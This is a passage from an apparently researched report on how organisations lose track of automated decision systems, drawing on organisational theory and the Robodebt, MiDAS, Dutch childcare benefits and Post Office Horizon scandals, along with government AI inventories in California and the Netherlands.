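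If Vaughan is right, people inside an organisation will miss a gradual shift of authority because they compare each month with the one before. At the invented benefits office, the override rate (the share of recommendations that officers reject) fell from 20% to 2% in about three years. If it fell by the same proportion each month, officers would have overruled the score on 200 claims per thousand in the first month and about 188 in the next, a drop small enough to look like noise. Someone who compared the latest month with the first would see the change at once, as would an officer returning from three years' leave.

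Both of Vaughan's cases ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often people relax a standard without harm. She herself warns that after an accident, people tend to overlook the mistakes an organisation avoided.

### Procedures that nobody is meant to test

NASA's staff took comfort from having followed the rules. Nine years before the Challenger disaster, John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) described organisations whose rules had much less to do with their work than NASA's did. They argued that organisations adopt many of their procedures, departments and job titles because the law, the professions and the public expect them. The expected structure brings in money and protects managers from accusations of negligence, whether or not it helps with the work.

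A general rule often suits a particular case badly. Enforcing it everywhere would slow the work down, and dropping it would damage the organisation's reputation. Organisations usually respond with what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers keep the official procedure, let staff do the work as they see fit, and avoid inspections that would record the difference between the two. Meyer and Rowan's main examples were American schools and hospitals. A school must have properly certified teachers and classified pupils, but it faces much less scrutiny of what the pupils learn. They contrasted schools with car makers, because a customer or a government can inspect each car and reject a bad one more easily than anyone can discredit a high-school graduate.

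A benefits decision is more like the graduate than the car. The rule that an officer reviews every claim reassures the public, but following it properly takes more hours than the office has. Meyer and Rowan would expect the office to keep the rule and avoid checking whether officers follow it. They would also expect little outside scrutiny, because they argue that ministries, boards and accrediting bodies also prefer to take the formal structure at face value. An auditor who asks only whether the office has a review procedure will correctly be told that it does, but won't learn whether officers follow it.

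Unlike NASA's top officials, the people doing the decoupled work usually know about the gap, because they manage it from day to day. Meyer and Rowan thought that mutual confidence and good faith might sometimes be the most reasonable way to get good work out of people whose official rules make no sense, and they did not call this fraud. Their article offers propositions for others to test, so it makes the mechanism plausible but does not show how common it is.

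### A decision that never took place

The office may never have held a meeting at which it agreed to let the score settle claims, so an investigator might search years of minutes without finding one. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) give a reason for this in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*. Drawing mainly on seven studies of universities, they describe what they call organised anarchies, in which goals are vague or inconsistent, members do not understand how the organisation works, and people drift in and out of decisions.

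They argued that problems and solutions arise separately in such organisations. An occasion for choosing, such as the renewal of a contract, works like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have. One person brings a grievance about workload, another a product he wants to sell. The decision depends on what is in the can at the time. They described a computer as "an answer actively looking for a question", not just a solution that somebody found for a payroll problem.

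They turned the idea into a computer simulation with ten decision makers, ten choices and twenty problems over twenty periods. Each problem became attached to a choice, and the decision makers made that choice once they had put in enough effort to deal with every problem attached to it. In each period, problems could move to another choice, and the decision makers worked on whichever choice was nearest to completion. Even under the heaviest load, their total effort was, in principle, just enough to solve every problem. But Managing Research Library's *garbage can decision process* explains that most decisions in the simulation solved nothing. Some were made by "oversight", quickly and before any problem could become attached, and others by "flight", only after the problems had moved elsewhere.

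The benefits office might renew its software contract in March while the team leader who worries that officers no longer read files is at a staffing meeting, so nobody raises the concern. In June, with nobody from the IT department present, another committee might cut ten posts because the software now does much of the sorting. Together, these decisions would make it very hard for officers to do anything but let the score settle claims, even though neither group decided that it should.

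Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, call the garbage can model by far the most influential model of its type, but it is a simulation, so it can only show what follows from the rules its designers chose. Cohen and colleagues said it describes part of what almost any organisation does, but never all of it. The model fits decisions on individual claims poorly, because they are routine and follow a clear procedure. It fits buying and renewing software much better.

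### Reasons not to know

Ignorance in these accounts can be unintended, but the sociologist Linsey McGoey studies cases in which not knowing is useful, which she calls strategic ignorance. *The Logic of Strategic Ignorance* (2012) examines how the US Food and Drug Administration licensed Ketek, an antibiotic later linked to liver failure. She found that doctors, regulators and manufacturers often competed to show that they had known least about a drug's risks. Knowledge would have obliged them to act earlier and made them liable afterwards.

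The director who promised parliament a human review of every claim is in the same position. If he asks for the override rate and learns it is 2%, he has to correct his statement or defend it, but if nobody calculates the figure, he can repeat the statement in good conscience. On McGoey's account, we should therefore expect gaps in exactly the records that would embarrass someone, including ones that would take little work to produce. A gap alone doesn't prove strategic ignorance, because offices also fail to count things when nobody thinks of it or the software doesn't support it. Better evidence would be a manager turning down a proposal to do the count.

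Thompson argues that this kind of ignorance excuses nobody. He rejects a plea of ignorance if an official arranged not to know or was negligent in not finding out. An executive is also responsible if she should have expected errors of that kind, even if she did not foresee the particular one. A director who gives officers far more claims than they can properly examine does not know which files went unread, but he should expect that many did.

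In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies describes a related arrangement he calls an accountability sink, in which a rule or system takes the place of a person's judgement and those it harms cannot reach anyone with the power to change the result. One of his cases comes from Schiphol airport in 1999, where staff of the Dutch airline KLM put 440 squirrels into a shredder because the animals had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following instructions, and the people who gave the instructions did not have to see the squirrels. A more everyday case is the passenger who shouts at a gate attendant about a cancelled flight. The attendant did not cancel the flight and cannot reinstate it, and the passenger has no way to reach anyone who can.

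Davies's account helps explain why organisations may not notice their mistakes, because complaints are one of the main ways they learn of them. If a claimant complains that the refusal of her claim makes no sense, and an officer replies that the system rated her as high risk, the complaint usually goes no further. The director then sees few complaints and concludes that the decisions are sound. This can happen without anyone intending it, but a manager who notices that it keeps complaints down has little incentive to change it.

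### Waiting for a colleague to speak

Suppose all the officers have realised that the score determines the decisions. Will one of them tell the director? The sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985) analysed such situations as the volunteer's dilemma. Any one of n people can put things right by reporting the problem, and each of them gains b if someone does. Anyone who reports it loses c, perhaps in time or in her manager's goodwill, and c is smaller than b. An officer on her own would speak up, for a net gain of b − c. With colleagues around, she would rather one of them did it.

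Let q be the probability that any one officer stays silent. If she speaks, she gets b − c for certain. If she stays silent, she gets b unless the other n − 1 officers are all silent too, so she can expect b(1 − q^(n−1)). When everyone behaves alike and nobody can gain by changing, these two amounts must be equal, so q^(n−1) = c/b and q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The probability that nobody speaks is q^n, which is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

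If the burden of speaking is half the benefit (c/b = 0.5), each of two officers speaks with probability 0.5, and both stay silent with probability 0.25. With ten officers, each speaks only about 7% of the time, and the probability that all stay silent rises to 0.46. With forty, as in the benefits office, it is 0.49. This probability never exceeds c/b, so most of the increase comes from adding the first few colleagues. Making it easier to speak reduces the chance of silence much more than having fewer people does. If the burden falls to a tenth of the benefit, the probability that all forty stay silent drops to 0.09.

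The same game has other solutions, in which everybody expects one particular person to speak and that person does. Thompson proposes a practical remedy close to this. He would appoint named overseers to watch how the organisation is structured and recommend changes, so that people know whom to blame if the overseers fail. He admits the irony of solving a problem of many hands by adding more hands. He also sees a conflict in the role, because overseers have to be independent but learn most from friends on the inside.

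Observations of real conflicts seem to contradict Diekmann's formula. Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander intervened in about nine in ten cases, and somebody was more likely to help when more bystanders were present. In laboratory versions of the game, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that each person volunteered less often in larger groups, as Diekmann predicted, but that, contrary to his theory, larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer at all.

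So numbers alone do not produce silence, and the circumstances also matter. People on a street can all see the fight, see that others have seen it, and see whether anyone has stepped in. The second person to help takes less risk than the first. An office where people report concerns privately is closer to Diekmann's setting, because an officer does not know whether a colleague has already spoken. It may well be worse. His model assumes that everyone has recognised the problem, whereas a slow change has no single event, like the start of a fight, that makes it obvious. The model also assumes that each person would gain more from a remedy (b) than they would lose by speaking (c). In the benefits office, most of the gain would go to claimants. If c is larger than b for every officer, nobody speaks, however many officers there are.

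An open meeting is more like the street, and in the NASA case Thiokol's engineers did object to the launch in front of managers from both organisations. The managers then asked them to prove that it was unsafe to fly, although NASA usually asked for proof that it was safe, and the engineers eventually fell silent. Diekmann's assumption that one person speaking up is enough did not hold there. Someone who reports that authority has shifted could face the same demand, and she could not prove it without a record of what officers thought before they saw the score.

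### Officials who did not know they had an algorithm

Between 2022 and 2024, Diletta Huyskes studied how Italian public bodies use automated systems. She reports in *The Machinery of Government* that she approached 35 people, 14 of whom agreed to an interview. She also attended seven conferences and policy meetings, and read official documents and public bodies' replies to freedom-of-information requests.

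Most of the systems Huyskes came across were simple, often no more than coded formulas and rules. An outsider with the documentation could have understood them, yet people inside and outside the public bodies could find out very little about them. Huyskes concludes that the opacity lay mainly in how people bought, ran and talked about the systems. One informant, from a state-controlled technology company, described the systems as "90% undocumented, 100 percent unshared".

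Several mechanisms from the older theories appear in her interviews. Suppliers often took the initiative and persuaded agencies to buy, much as Cohen and colleagues described. An informant at Italy's data protection authority said that many administrations do not realise that the software they have bought contains an algorithm. One important agency told Huyskes's colleagues that it "did not use algorithms, only computer systems", and so had nothing to disclose. The data protection informant also suspected some administrations of deliberate evasion, saying that when they refuse to release a privacy assessment on the grounds that it contains personal data, the real reason is often that they never carried one out.

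The study also suggests that organisations sometimes overstate AI's influence. A lawyer told Huyskes that administrations blame "the system" for what look like human errors. Officials who do this exaggerate the software's role because it is convenient to blame. An investigator therefore cannot accept either "the computer decided" or "the officer decided" without checking.

Huyskes's main case is the Buona Scuola ("good school") reform of 2015, in which the Italian government recruited about 100,000 teachers and used an algorithm to assign them to schools. The algorithm sent many of them far from where they had asked to go, often from the south to the north. Teachers noticed quickly because they could compare their scores and postings with those of colleagues, and in 2019 administrative judges criticised the ministry for leaving the decisions to an algorithm that no human had checked. A refused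 claimant sees only her own letter, so she cannot make that kind of comparison. In 2022 the education ministry released full documentation, including the code, to campaigners who asked for it. This supports Huyskes's argument, since the technology had evidently not been what prevented disclosure.

Huyskes has weaker evidence of how common this unawareness is. The most direct statements come largely from one informant at the data protection authority, who was describing other people's offices, and the study does not measure how many officials were unaware. Huyskes treats the refusals to talk as a finding, and they may be one, but some of those 21 people may have been busy, or wary of a researcher who had led advocacy at a digital rights group, a role she discloses. We also can't infer much from simple Italian formulas about large language models, whose workings are hard to follow even with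 every document in hand. The study does show that an organisation can lose track of an automated system that is technically simple.

### Could not see, did not look, did not say

These accounts describe three different failures, and an investigator can tell them apart by what turns up when she finally asks.

Sometimes nobody could see what was happening, because the information did not exist or lay in pieces that no one person could put together. One would expect this failure from many hands and from structural secrecy. NASA's top officials were in this situation, though they had read everything put in front of them. At the benefits office, even a capable outsider with every file and password could not say how often the score changed an officer's mind.

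In other organisations the evidence exists but nobody looks at it. If the benefits office stores each score next to each outcome, an analyst could work out the override rate in an afternoon. A steep fall would at least give the director reason to ask questions. Decoupling and strategic ignorance both lead people to leave such figures unexamined, and accountability sinks block the complaints that might have prompted them to look. A more innocent reason, from the garbage can model, is that the person who would have looked was busy with something else.

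People may also notice what has happened but say nothing, or mention it only to each other. Officers who have stopped reading files know that they have. Where this is the failure, staff readily describe the practice when someone outside their chain of command asks in confidence, and nobody in the office is surprised by the answer. Diekmann's model explains part of the silence. The engineers' experience on the eve of the Challenger launch explains another part, because people who have seen a colleague speak up without effect will reasonably see less value in trying.

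One organisation can suffer from all of these failures at once, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. Better logging would help an office where nobody could see who was deciding, but where nobody looks it only adds to the unread records. A confidential reporting line is useless if the staff know no more than the director. People can also mistake one failure for another. A director who hears no concerns may assume that there was nothing to see, when forty officers could have told him what was happening.

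## How did automated decisions in public bodies go wrong for years?

Four scandals provide a test of these ideas. In each, a public body relied on a computer's output to accuse people of owing or stealing money, and the output was often wrong. They are Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's MiDAS unemployment system, the Dutch childcare benefits affair and the British Post Office's Horizon system. All four systems predate modern language models, and most were simple. Robodebt did little more than division, MiDAS applied fixed rules and Horizon kept branch accounts. Only the Dutch model learned from past cases. Inquiries, courts and auditors have since investigated what officials knew and when, using legal powers that ordinary researchers lack. Their findings help show whether the people in charge could not see what was happening, did not look or did not say.

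### Robodebt

Australian social security payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures, which come from employers, can cover a whole year. Before 2015, the Department of Human Services treated a mismatch between the two as a reason to investigate. Its officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could compel evidence, traced how the department replaced this work. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

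Under Robodebt, the department asked the recipient to explain the mismatch online. If she did not reply, or only confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period and raised a debt for any fortnight when the average was too high for the benefit she had received. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and truthfully declared no income for the other 13 fortnights. Her A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

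The department wanted its staff involved as little as possible, and left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Recipients now had to do the investigating themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left five years earlier. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online version.

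The Commonwealth unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people over the life of the Robodebt scheme, according to the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The Commonwealth recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. Beach also noted many documented deaths connected with the debts.

The first warnings came before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. That year, Human Services also compared averaged debts with debts its staff had calculated by hand. Just over 95% differed, according to a summary of the inquiry's report that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released. In February 2015, a brief to the social services minister, Scott Morrison,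 stated that the proposal would need new legislation. The paper that went to Cabinet the next month left out averaging, stated that no legislation was needed, and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would not change.

More warnings came once the scheme was running at scale. Newspapers were widely reporting wrong debts by January 2017. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, began to rule that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The Canberra Times reported that the department neither appealed these rulings nor changed its practice. Another 114 rulings accepted averaging, but the Royal Commission found that they were made without considering the relevant law. The New Daily (2023) reported that the manager of the appeals branch told the inquiry she had not read a key ruling, and that a branch of 400 people could not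 read all 13,000 decisions a year. That is about 33 decisions per person, so the bigger obstacle was that the branch had no reliable way to pick out the important ones.

Two Federal Court cases ended the scheme. In the first, the department recalculated the debt as zero, which left the court with no dispute to settle. A University of Sydney explainer (2023) describes this as "gaming" the challenge. But the case also led the department to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September 2019 that averaging could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government conceded the second case and, in November 2019, stopped raising debts from averaging alone, five years after its lawyers first expressed doubts.

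The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reported on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred. It found serious corrupt conduct by two former officials. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had misled Social Services in 2015 by indicating that the scheme would not use averaging, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, and referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial. In June 2026, Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of A$112 million from 2021. The Department of Social Services expected payments to begin before the end of the year (*Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*).

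### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had been under pressure to find fraud. In 2010, after the financial crisis, it owed the federal government $3.8 billion (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024). The next year, state auditors estimated that mistakes and fraud had cost $260 million (Michigan Public, *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office*, 2011).

In October 2013 the agency began using MiDAS, a system that cost about $47 million, to make fraud findings automatically. When a claimant's records did not match an employer's, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, and it could treat a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. It also searched claims from the previous six years, so many questionnaires went to people who no longer checked their agency accounts. The state later acknowledged that nobody had checked the computer's conclusions before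 it added large penalties, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024).

InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that, of about 50,000 fraud findings up to August 2015, the state confirmed that more than 20,000 were false and expected the number to rise. The often-quoted error rate of 93% applies only to findings that no human had reviewed. When the state later checked findings in which staff had played some part, it judged 44% of those wrong too. Human involvement evidently reduced errors, but the error rate was still unacceptably high.

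The earliest warnings were in the appeals. State auditors found in February 2016 that only 8% of appealed fraud findings had been upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so this does not measure the overall error rate, but it should have alarmed anyone tracking the appeals. In April 2016 the auditors added that the agency had not properly notified people in 2014, so many of them could not appeal in time. This also cut off the agency's main source of information about its mistakes.

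Claimants and their lawyers sued in 2015, and automatic findings ended that August, 22 months after they began. By 2017, when Michigan Public published *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud*, the agency had moved away from the automated system and reassigned its director. The Michigan Attorney General (2022) announced a $20 million settlement seven years after the suit began, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, about 8,100 of some 40,000 people accused were eligible for compensation, which averages roughly $2,500 each before legal fees.

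### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and reclaims it if they turn out not to qualify. From 2013 it used a risk classification model to score applications, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. An April 2022 analysis, cited in a document from the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2024), found that one of the model's indicators had a discriminatory effect. The people it selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality. The authority had also used the scores for purposes other than choosing files to check.

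Officials did much of the damage in the affair, although writers often describe it as the work of an algorithm. *The Automated State* (Engstrom, 2024), for instance, refers to an automated system that wrongly accused 20,000 families. (The compensation authority later recognised roughly twice as many parents as victims.) Officials stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency, and they could demand a full year's allowance back because a parent could not prove she had paid a small part of the costs herself. The accounting firm PwC studied how the authority had used the scores in its partnerships with other public bodies and found that this had not directly led to stopped or corrected allowances. The finding covers only that use, so it does not rule out that the model caused harm in other ways, but nobody can attribute all the harm to the model either.

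Parents were already contesting decisions in 2014. In March 2017 a legal adviser inside the tax authority wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate families, and the National Ombudsman published a critical report that August. Yet the harsh repayment rule lasted until October 2019, when the country's highest administrative court, which had upheld it for years, changed its position. The authority switched the model off in 2020. A lawyer for the parents, two persistent members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws made the affair public, and the government resigned in January 2021. Prosecutors decided that month not to open a criminal case against the tax authority.

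A parliamentary inquiry then asked why this had happened. Its report, the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law"), concluded in 2024 that all three branches of the state had been blind, in a hardened political climate. Its chair, van Nispen (2024), spoke of a ruthless hunt for fraud. Even then, the model's origins were still unclear. In January 2025, an MP asked for one last attempt to reconstruct how it had come about and why it contained certain indicators, according to a letter from the ministry's benefits directorate, DG Toeslagen (2025).

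### Horizon

Subpostmasters run post office branches as independent businesses, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing money. From 1999 it replaced their paper accounts with Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. If a count found less, the subpostmaster usually had to make up the difference. Post Office staff investigated shortfalls, and in England and Wales the Post Office could prosecute people itself. Judges and juries then decided whether the accused were guilty.

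Faults in Horizon could make money appear to be missing. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that about 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongfully prosecuted. Many others paid for losses that never occurred. The public inquiry, led by Sir Wyn Williams, found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and more than 13 may have killed themselves, according to the BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims*.

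Subpostmasters were reporting unexplained shortfalls by 2000, and helpline staff told many of them that nobody else had the problem. In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters with similar experiences. In 2013 forensic accountants hired by the Post Office reported defects in Horizon, and a barrister warned the Post Office that Fujitsu's expert witness had failed to tell courts about known bugs. The Post Office ended its Horizon prosecutions by 2015 but continued to defend the system. A lawsuit by 555 subpostmasters finally exposed it when a High Court judge ruled in December 2019 that Horizon had contained bugs capable of causing shortfalls. Courts, and later parliament, overturned convictions in large numbers only after that ruling.

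Williams published the first volume of his final report on the Post Office's Horizon system in July 2025. He said Post Office employees, including senior ones, "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors (Neighbourhood Retailer, *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"*). Yet they "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). The Post Office's chair, Railton, admitted in *We apologise unreservedly* that the organisation had not listened to its postmasters. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry asked the government, and where appropriate the Post Office and Fujitsu, to respond to its recommendations by October 2025 (*Volume 1 Rapid Read*, 2025). By mid-2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion in redress. Police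 were investigating several suspects that year but had charged nobody.

### Who knew that a system was deciding?

In these cases, we find hardly any officials who ran the systems without realising that the systems were settling the outcomes. We would expect to find more if organisations lose track of who decides.

| Case | People harmed | First clear warning | Harm stopped | Delay | What exposed it | Those in charge of the system |
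|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 433,000 | Late 2014, government lawyers | November 2019 | 5 years | Federal Court cases | Knew of the problem and carried on |
| MiDAS | More than 20,000 | Appeals, from 2013 or 2014 | August 2015 | Under 2 years | Lawsuits, then audits | Knew it decided; unclear when they knew it erred |
| Dutch affair | At least 20,000 families | March 2017, internal legal memo | October 2019 | 2½ years | A lawyer, MPs and journalists | Knew of the harm and carried on |
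| Horizon | About 1,000 prosecuted, others charged for losses | 2000, subpostmasters | 2015 | 15 years | Lawsuit by 555 subpostmasters | Knew, or should have known, and carried on |

The delays are only roughly comparable because they depend on what counts as a warning. The Dutch figure would double if counted from parents' first challenges in 2014, and the Post Office's would fall to two years if counted from the barrister's advice in 2013.

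Robodebt's designers built income averaging into it, and the expected savings depended on removing staff. Michigan bought MiDAS to make fraud findings. Both organisations had openly handed decisions to a machine. The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026) argues this about Robodebt, adding that people decided on the scheme and automation made it possible. In the Netherlands, officials still made the decisions that ruined families, so most of the real authority lay outside the automated system.

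The people meant to oversee the systems were more often unaware of the problems. Wilson's department had warned against averaging in 2014 but dropped its objection after Human Services assured it that the scheme would not use the method. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson failed to check this assurance and later discovered that it was false. Cabinet approved a paper that did not mention averaging. Social Services misled the Ombudsman's office, and in April 2017 he reported that the system followed the law. Ministers quoted his report as proof for two years.

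The two Australian inquiries disagree about how much Morrison should have noticed as minister. The Royal Commission held that he knew of the earlier legal warning and should have asked why it had disappeared. The Anti-Corruption Commission replied that his portfolio alone had 51 proposals in that budget, and that ministers had to rely on departments to check them. In the economists' model described earlier, a superior who trusts her adviser and has no time to investigate behaves this way. But just a few weeks before, Morrison had signed a document that contradicted the advice, so one question would have been enough, and asking it required no expertise. The Royal Commission is more convincing about what he should have done. His failure to ask does not make him dishonest, and the Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that he was.

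The Horizon criminal trials come closest to a shift of authority that the formal decision-makers did not notice. Jurors had the authority to convict, but they could not have known how much of the decision they were delegating to a computer system. If the only evidence that money is missing is a balance on a screen, and the defendant cannot obtain the records needed to challenge it, the balance largely settles the verdict. English law made this more likely by presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Fujitsu held most of that evidence. Its staff could also alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

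These cases show that overseers can be badly wrong about what a system does, sometimes for a decade, while people closer to it know a good deal. None of them shows a whole organisation failing to notice that software had taken over its decisions, which is the broader claim that prompted this report.

### Was the delay a matter of not seeing?

One way to judge how much opacity contributed is to measure how long each practice continued after someone with the power to stop it had the relevant facts. For Robodebt, Beach wrote that the lack of a legal basis was certainly clear by 2017, if not in March 2015. The scheme ran for nearly three more years after the press coverage of January 2017, which is more than half of the whole delay. It continued for 15 months after a law firm, Clayton Utz, gave Social Services draft advice in August 2018 that averaging was not lawful. It ended about two months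 after the Solicitor-General's advice, which the government could not easily ignore. At the Dutch tax authority, the entire two and a half years in the table came after its own lawyer had explained the problem.

People also chose much of the opacity in these cases. Robodebt's debt notices did not explain the calculation, and because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, one recipient could not learn that another had won. Social Services never had the Clayton Utz draft finalised. Human Services paid PwC to review how the scheme operated, but never took delivery of its critical report. Declining to take the report looks very much like what McGoey calls strategic ignorance.

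Officials had financial and political reasons to avoid the facts. The Australian government expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and the Anti-Corruption Commission describes unreasonable pressure on staff to deliver it in time. The Post Office had reason to fear that admitting errors would reopen every conviction that rested on Horizon.

Legal advice could have shortened the delays, but sometimes it lengthened them. When the Ombudsman began asking questions in 2017, an in-house lawyer at Social Services wrote an opinion supporting averaging "as a last resort", citing no legislation or case law. Dutch officials could point to judgments from the highest administrative court, and the Post Office to a long series of guilty verdicts. An official who doubted the system would have had to challenge what looked like settled law.

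Contempt for the people complaining also did damage, because it makes an organisation less able to see its own mistakes, even when every record is available. Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and Dutch politicians wanted fraudsters caught. If officials expect claimants to cheat, a large number of fraud findings looks like success, and an angry complaint looks like something a cheat would send. MiDAS produced so many fraud findings that officials should have suspected a fault, but they could take the numbers as proof that the agency had at last dealt with the fraud its auditors had criticised in 2011.

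Robodebt provides the strongest evidence of ignorance, but poor access to records had made officials look more ignorant than they were. The Anti-Corruption Commission partly blamed the compliance branch's "profound ignorance of social security law and legislation". When a judge approved the first settlement in 2021, he found little evidence that senior people had known the scheme was unlawful, and recalled the saying that one should usually prefer a stuff-up to a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government, and many of those it published had never reached the claimants' lawyers. By 2026, Beach thought the case for deliberate or reckless misconduct was even stronger from 2017 onwards than for 2015, although the settlement meant that no court had to decide it.

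On balance, incentives and contempt explain more of the delay than opacity does in the Robodebt and Dutch cases. These causes are harder to separate in the Horizon case, because the Post Office could hold its position for so long only while each subpostmaster believed she was the only one affected. It is hard to say much about MiDAS because too little is public about who in Michigan read the appeal figures, though the agency stopped the practice within months of the lawsuits. Better records alone would not have ended any of these practices, but they would have made them much harder for officials to defend.

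### The failures nobody has found

All four cases are known because somebody exposed them, which limits what they can show about undetected influence. As an invented example, if 100 public bodies had a faulty system, officials might know about it in half of them. Those cases would leave memos to leak and colleagues to testify, so perhaps one in five would come to light, compared with perhaps one in fifty where nobody knew. The public would then hear of ten scandals in which officials knew and one in which they did not, although both kinds were equally common. So while the table has no clear case of unnoticed control, that is only weak evidence that such cases are rare.

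The selection also exaggerates delay and blame. An agency that heeds its first warning and fixes the fault in a month does not face a royal commission. An inquiry that reads hundreds of thousands of documents after a disaster will probably find an early warning, but it might also find one in the files of programmes that turned out well. Engstrom objects to constantly recycling the worst cases, such as MiDAS. He would rather researchers studied how a wider range of public bodies use their tools from day to day.

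These scandals were also easier to expose because each victim received a demand for money and knew whether it was wrong, or at least knew that she had not stolen anything. A claimant refused by the invented benefits office can't be sure whether the decision was wrong, so she may never suspect an error.

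## Do organisations know where they use AI today?

The four scandals came to light only after the systems had harmed people. Governments can also ask their agencies in advance which systems they rely on. Several now require an AI inventory, which lists the AI systems an organisation uses and what each is for. Auditors and journalists have checked some of these inventories and found serious gaps. An agency that cannot name its AI systems is unlikely to notice that one of them has taken over its decisions.

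### From none to six in California

A 2023 California law requires the state's Department of Technology to list every "high-risk automated decision system" that state agencies use, buy, develop or propose, and to send the list to the legislature each year. For the first list, the department emailed instructions to 204 agencies and sent weekly reminders. According to its report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 agencies replied, and none reported a high-risk system.

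That was hard to believe. *California Admits Using High-Risk AI*, Johnson's article for the news site CalMatters, notes that the state's prisons department had been scoring inmates with a program called COMPAS for at least a decade. The employment department had used a fraud detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 people between Christmas and New Year in 2020.

The state's second list, released in June 2026, had six systems in use. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* describes three that score prisoners or people on parole, including COMPAS, and one that checks unemployment claims for fraud. California State University uses the other two, one to monitor students for signs of cheating in online exams and one to estimate whether AI wrote their essays.

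The legal definition was the same in both years, so its wording can't explain the change. Johnson reports that the technology department attributes the change to evaluating the answers more thoroughly and meeting agencies to question them. But the department describes meeting only agencies that had already declared a system. Such meetings can remove entries that don't belong on the list, but they can't reveal a system that an agency never mentioned. The prisons department probably changed its answer for some other reason, perhaps because CalMatters had publicised the omissions in the meantime. Another 165 agencies reported nothing from the start, and the technology department describes no comparable check on them.

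### What counts as a system

The California law defines an automated decision system as a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, that produces a simplified output such as a score or a recommendation. The output must assist or replace human discretion and materially affect people. A system is high-risk if the decisions it assists or replaces have a legal or similarly significant effect, for instance on someone's housing, job or health care. The law exempts calculators, databases and spam filters.

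The score in the invented benefits office would clearly qualify. The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* includes an almost identical example, in which employees rely on a system that recommends whether to approve or deny benefits. Real systems are often harder to classify, and in the same guidance the department tells agencies that need help interpreting the law to ask their own lawyers.

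Six agencies reported seven further systems and then withdrew them, with the technology department's agreement. Most of the withdrawals look reasonable. The transport department's two systems supported traffic research and did not affect identifiable people. A cybersecurity tool was withdrawn for a similar reason, as was a science museum's camera system, which had its automated features switched off. The finance department also withdrew an AI tool for analysing bills before the legislature.

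The other two are more debatable. The Department of Rehabilitation withdrew a system called "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling", saying it only compiled data. The law covers data analytics but exempts compilations of data, so whether it covers this system depends on which description fits. A health agency withdrew its funding portal because the portal used no machine learning, statistics, AI or analytics to determine eligibility. That may be legally correct, but fixed rules can also reject applicants.

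The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the Dutch government's spending and performance, used a similar definition when it asked 70 government organisations about their AI. It counted only systems that learn from data and excluded simple rule-based ones. An AI inventory using that definition would have left out Robodebt, MiDAS and Horizon.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports that organisations told the court about 433 AI systems, of which 120 were in use and most of the rest were experiments or had ended. Only 5% of the 433 were in the government's public register of algorithms, but the rules did not yet require most of them to be there. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025) reports that the register has since grown to 1,000 algorithms,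 but many of these are not AI, so this figure is not comparable with the 433.

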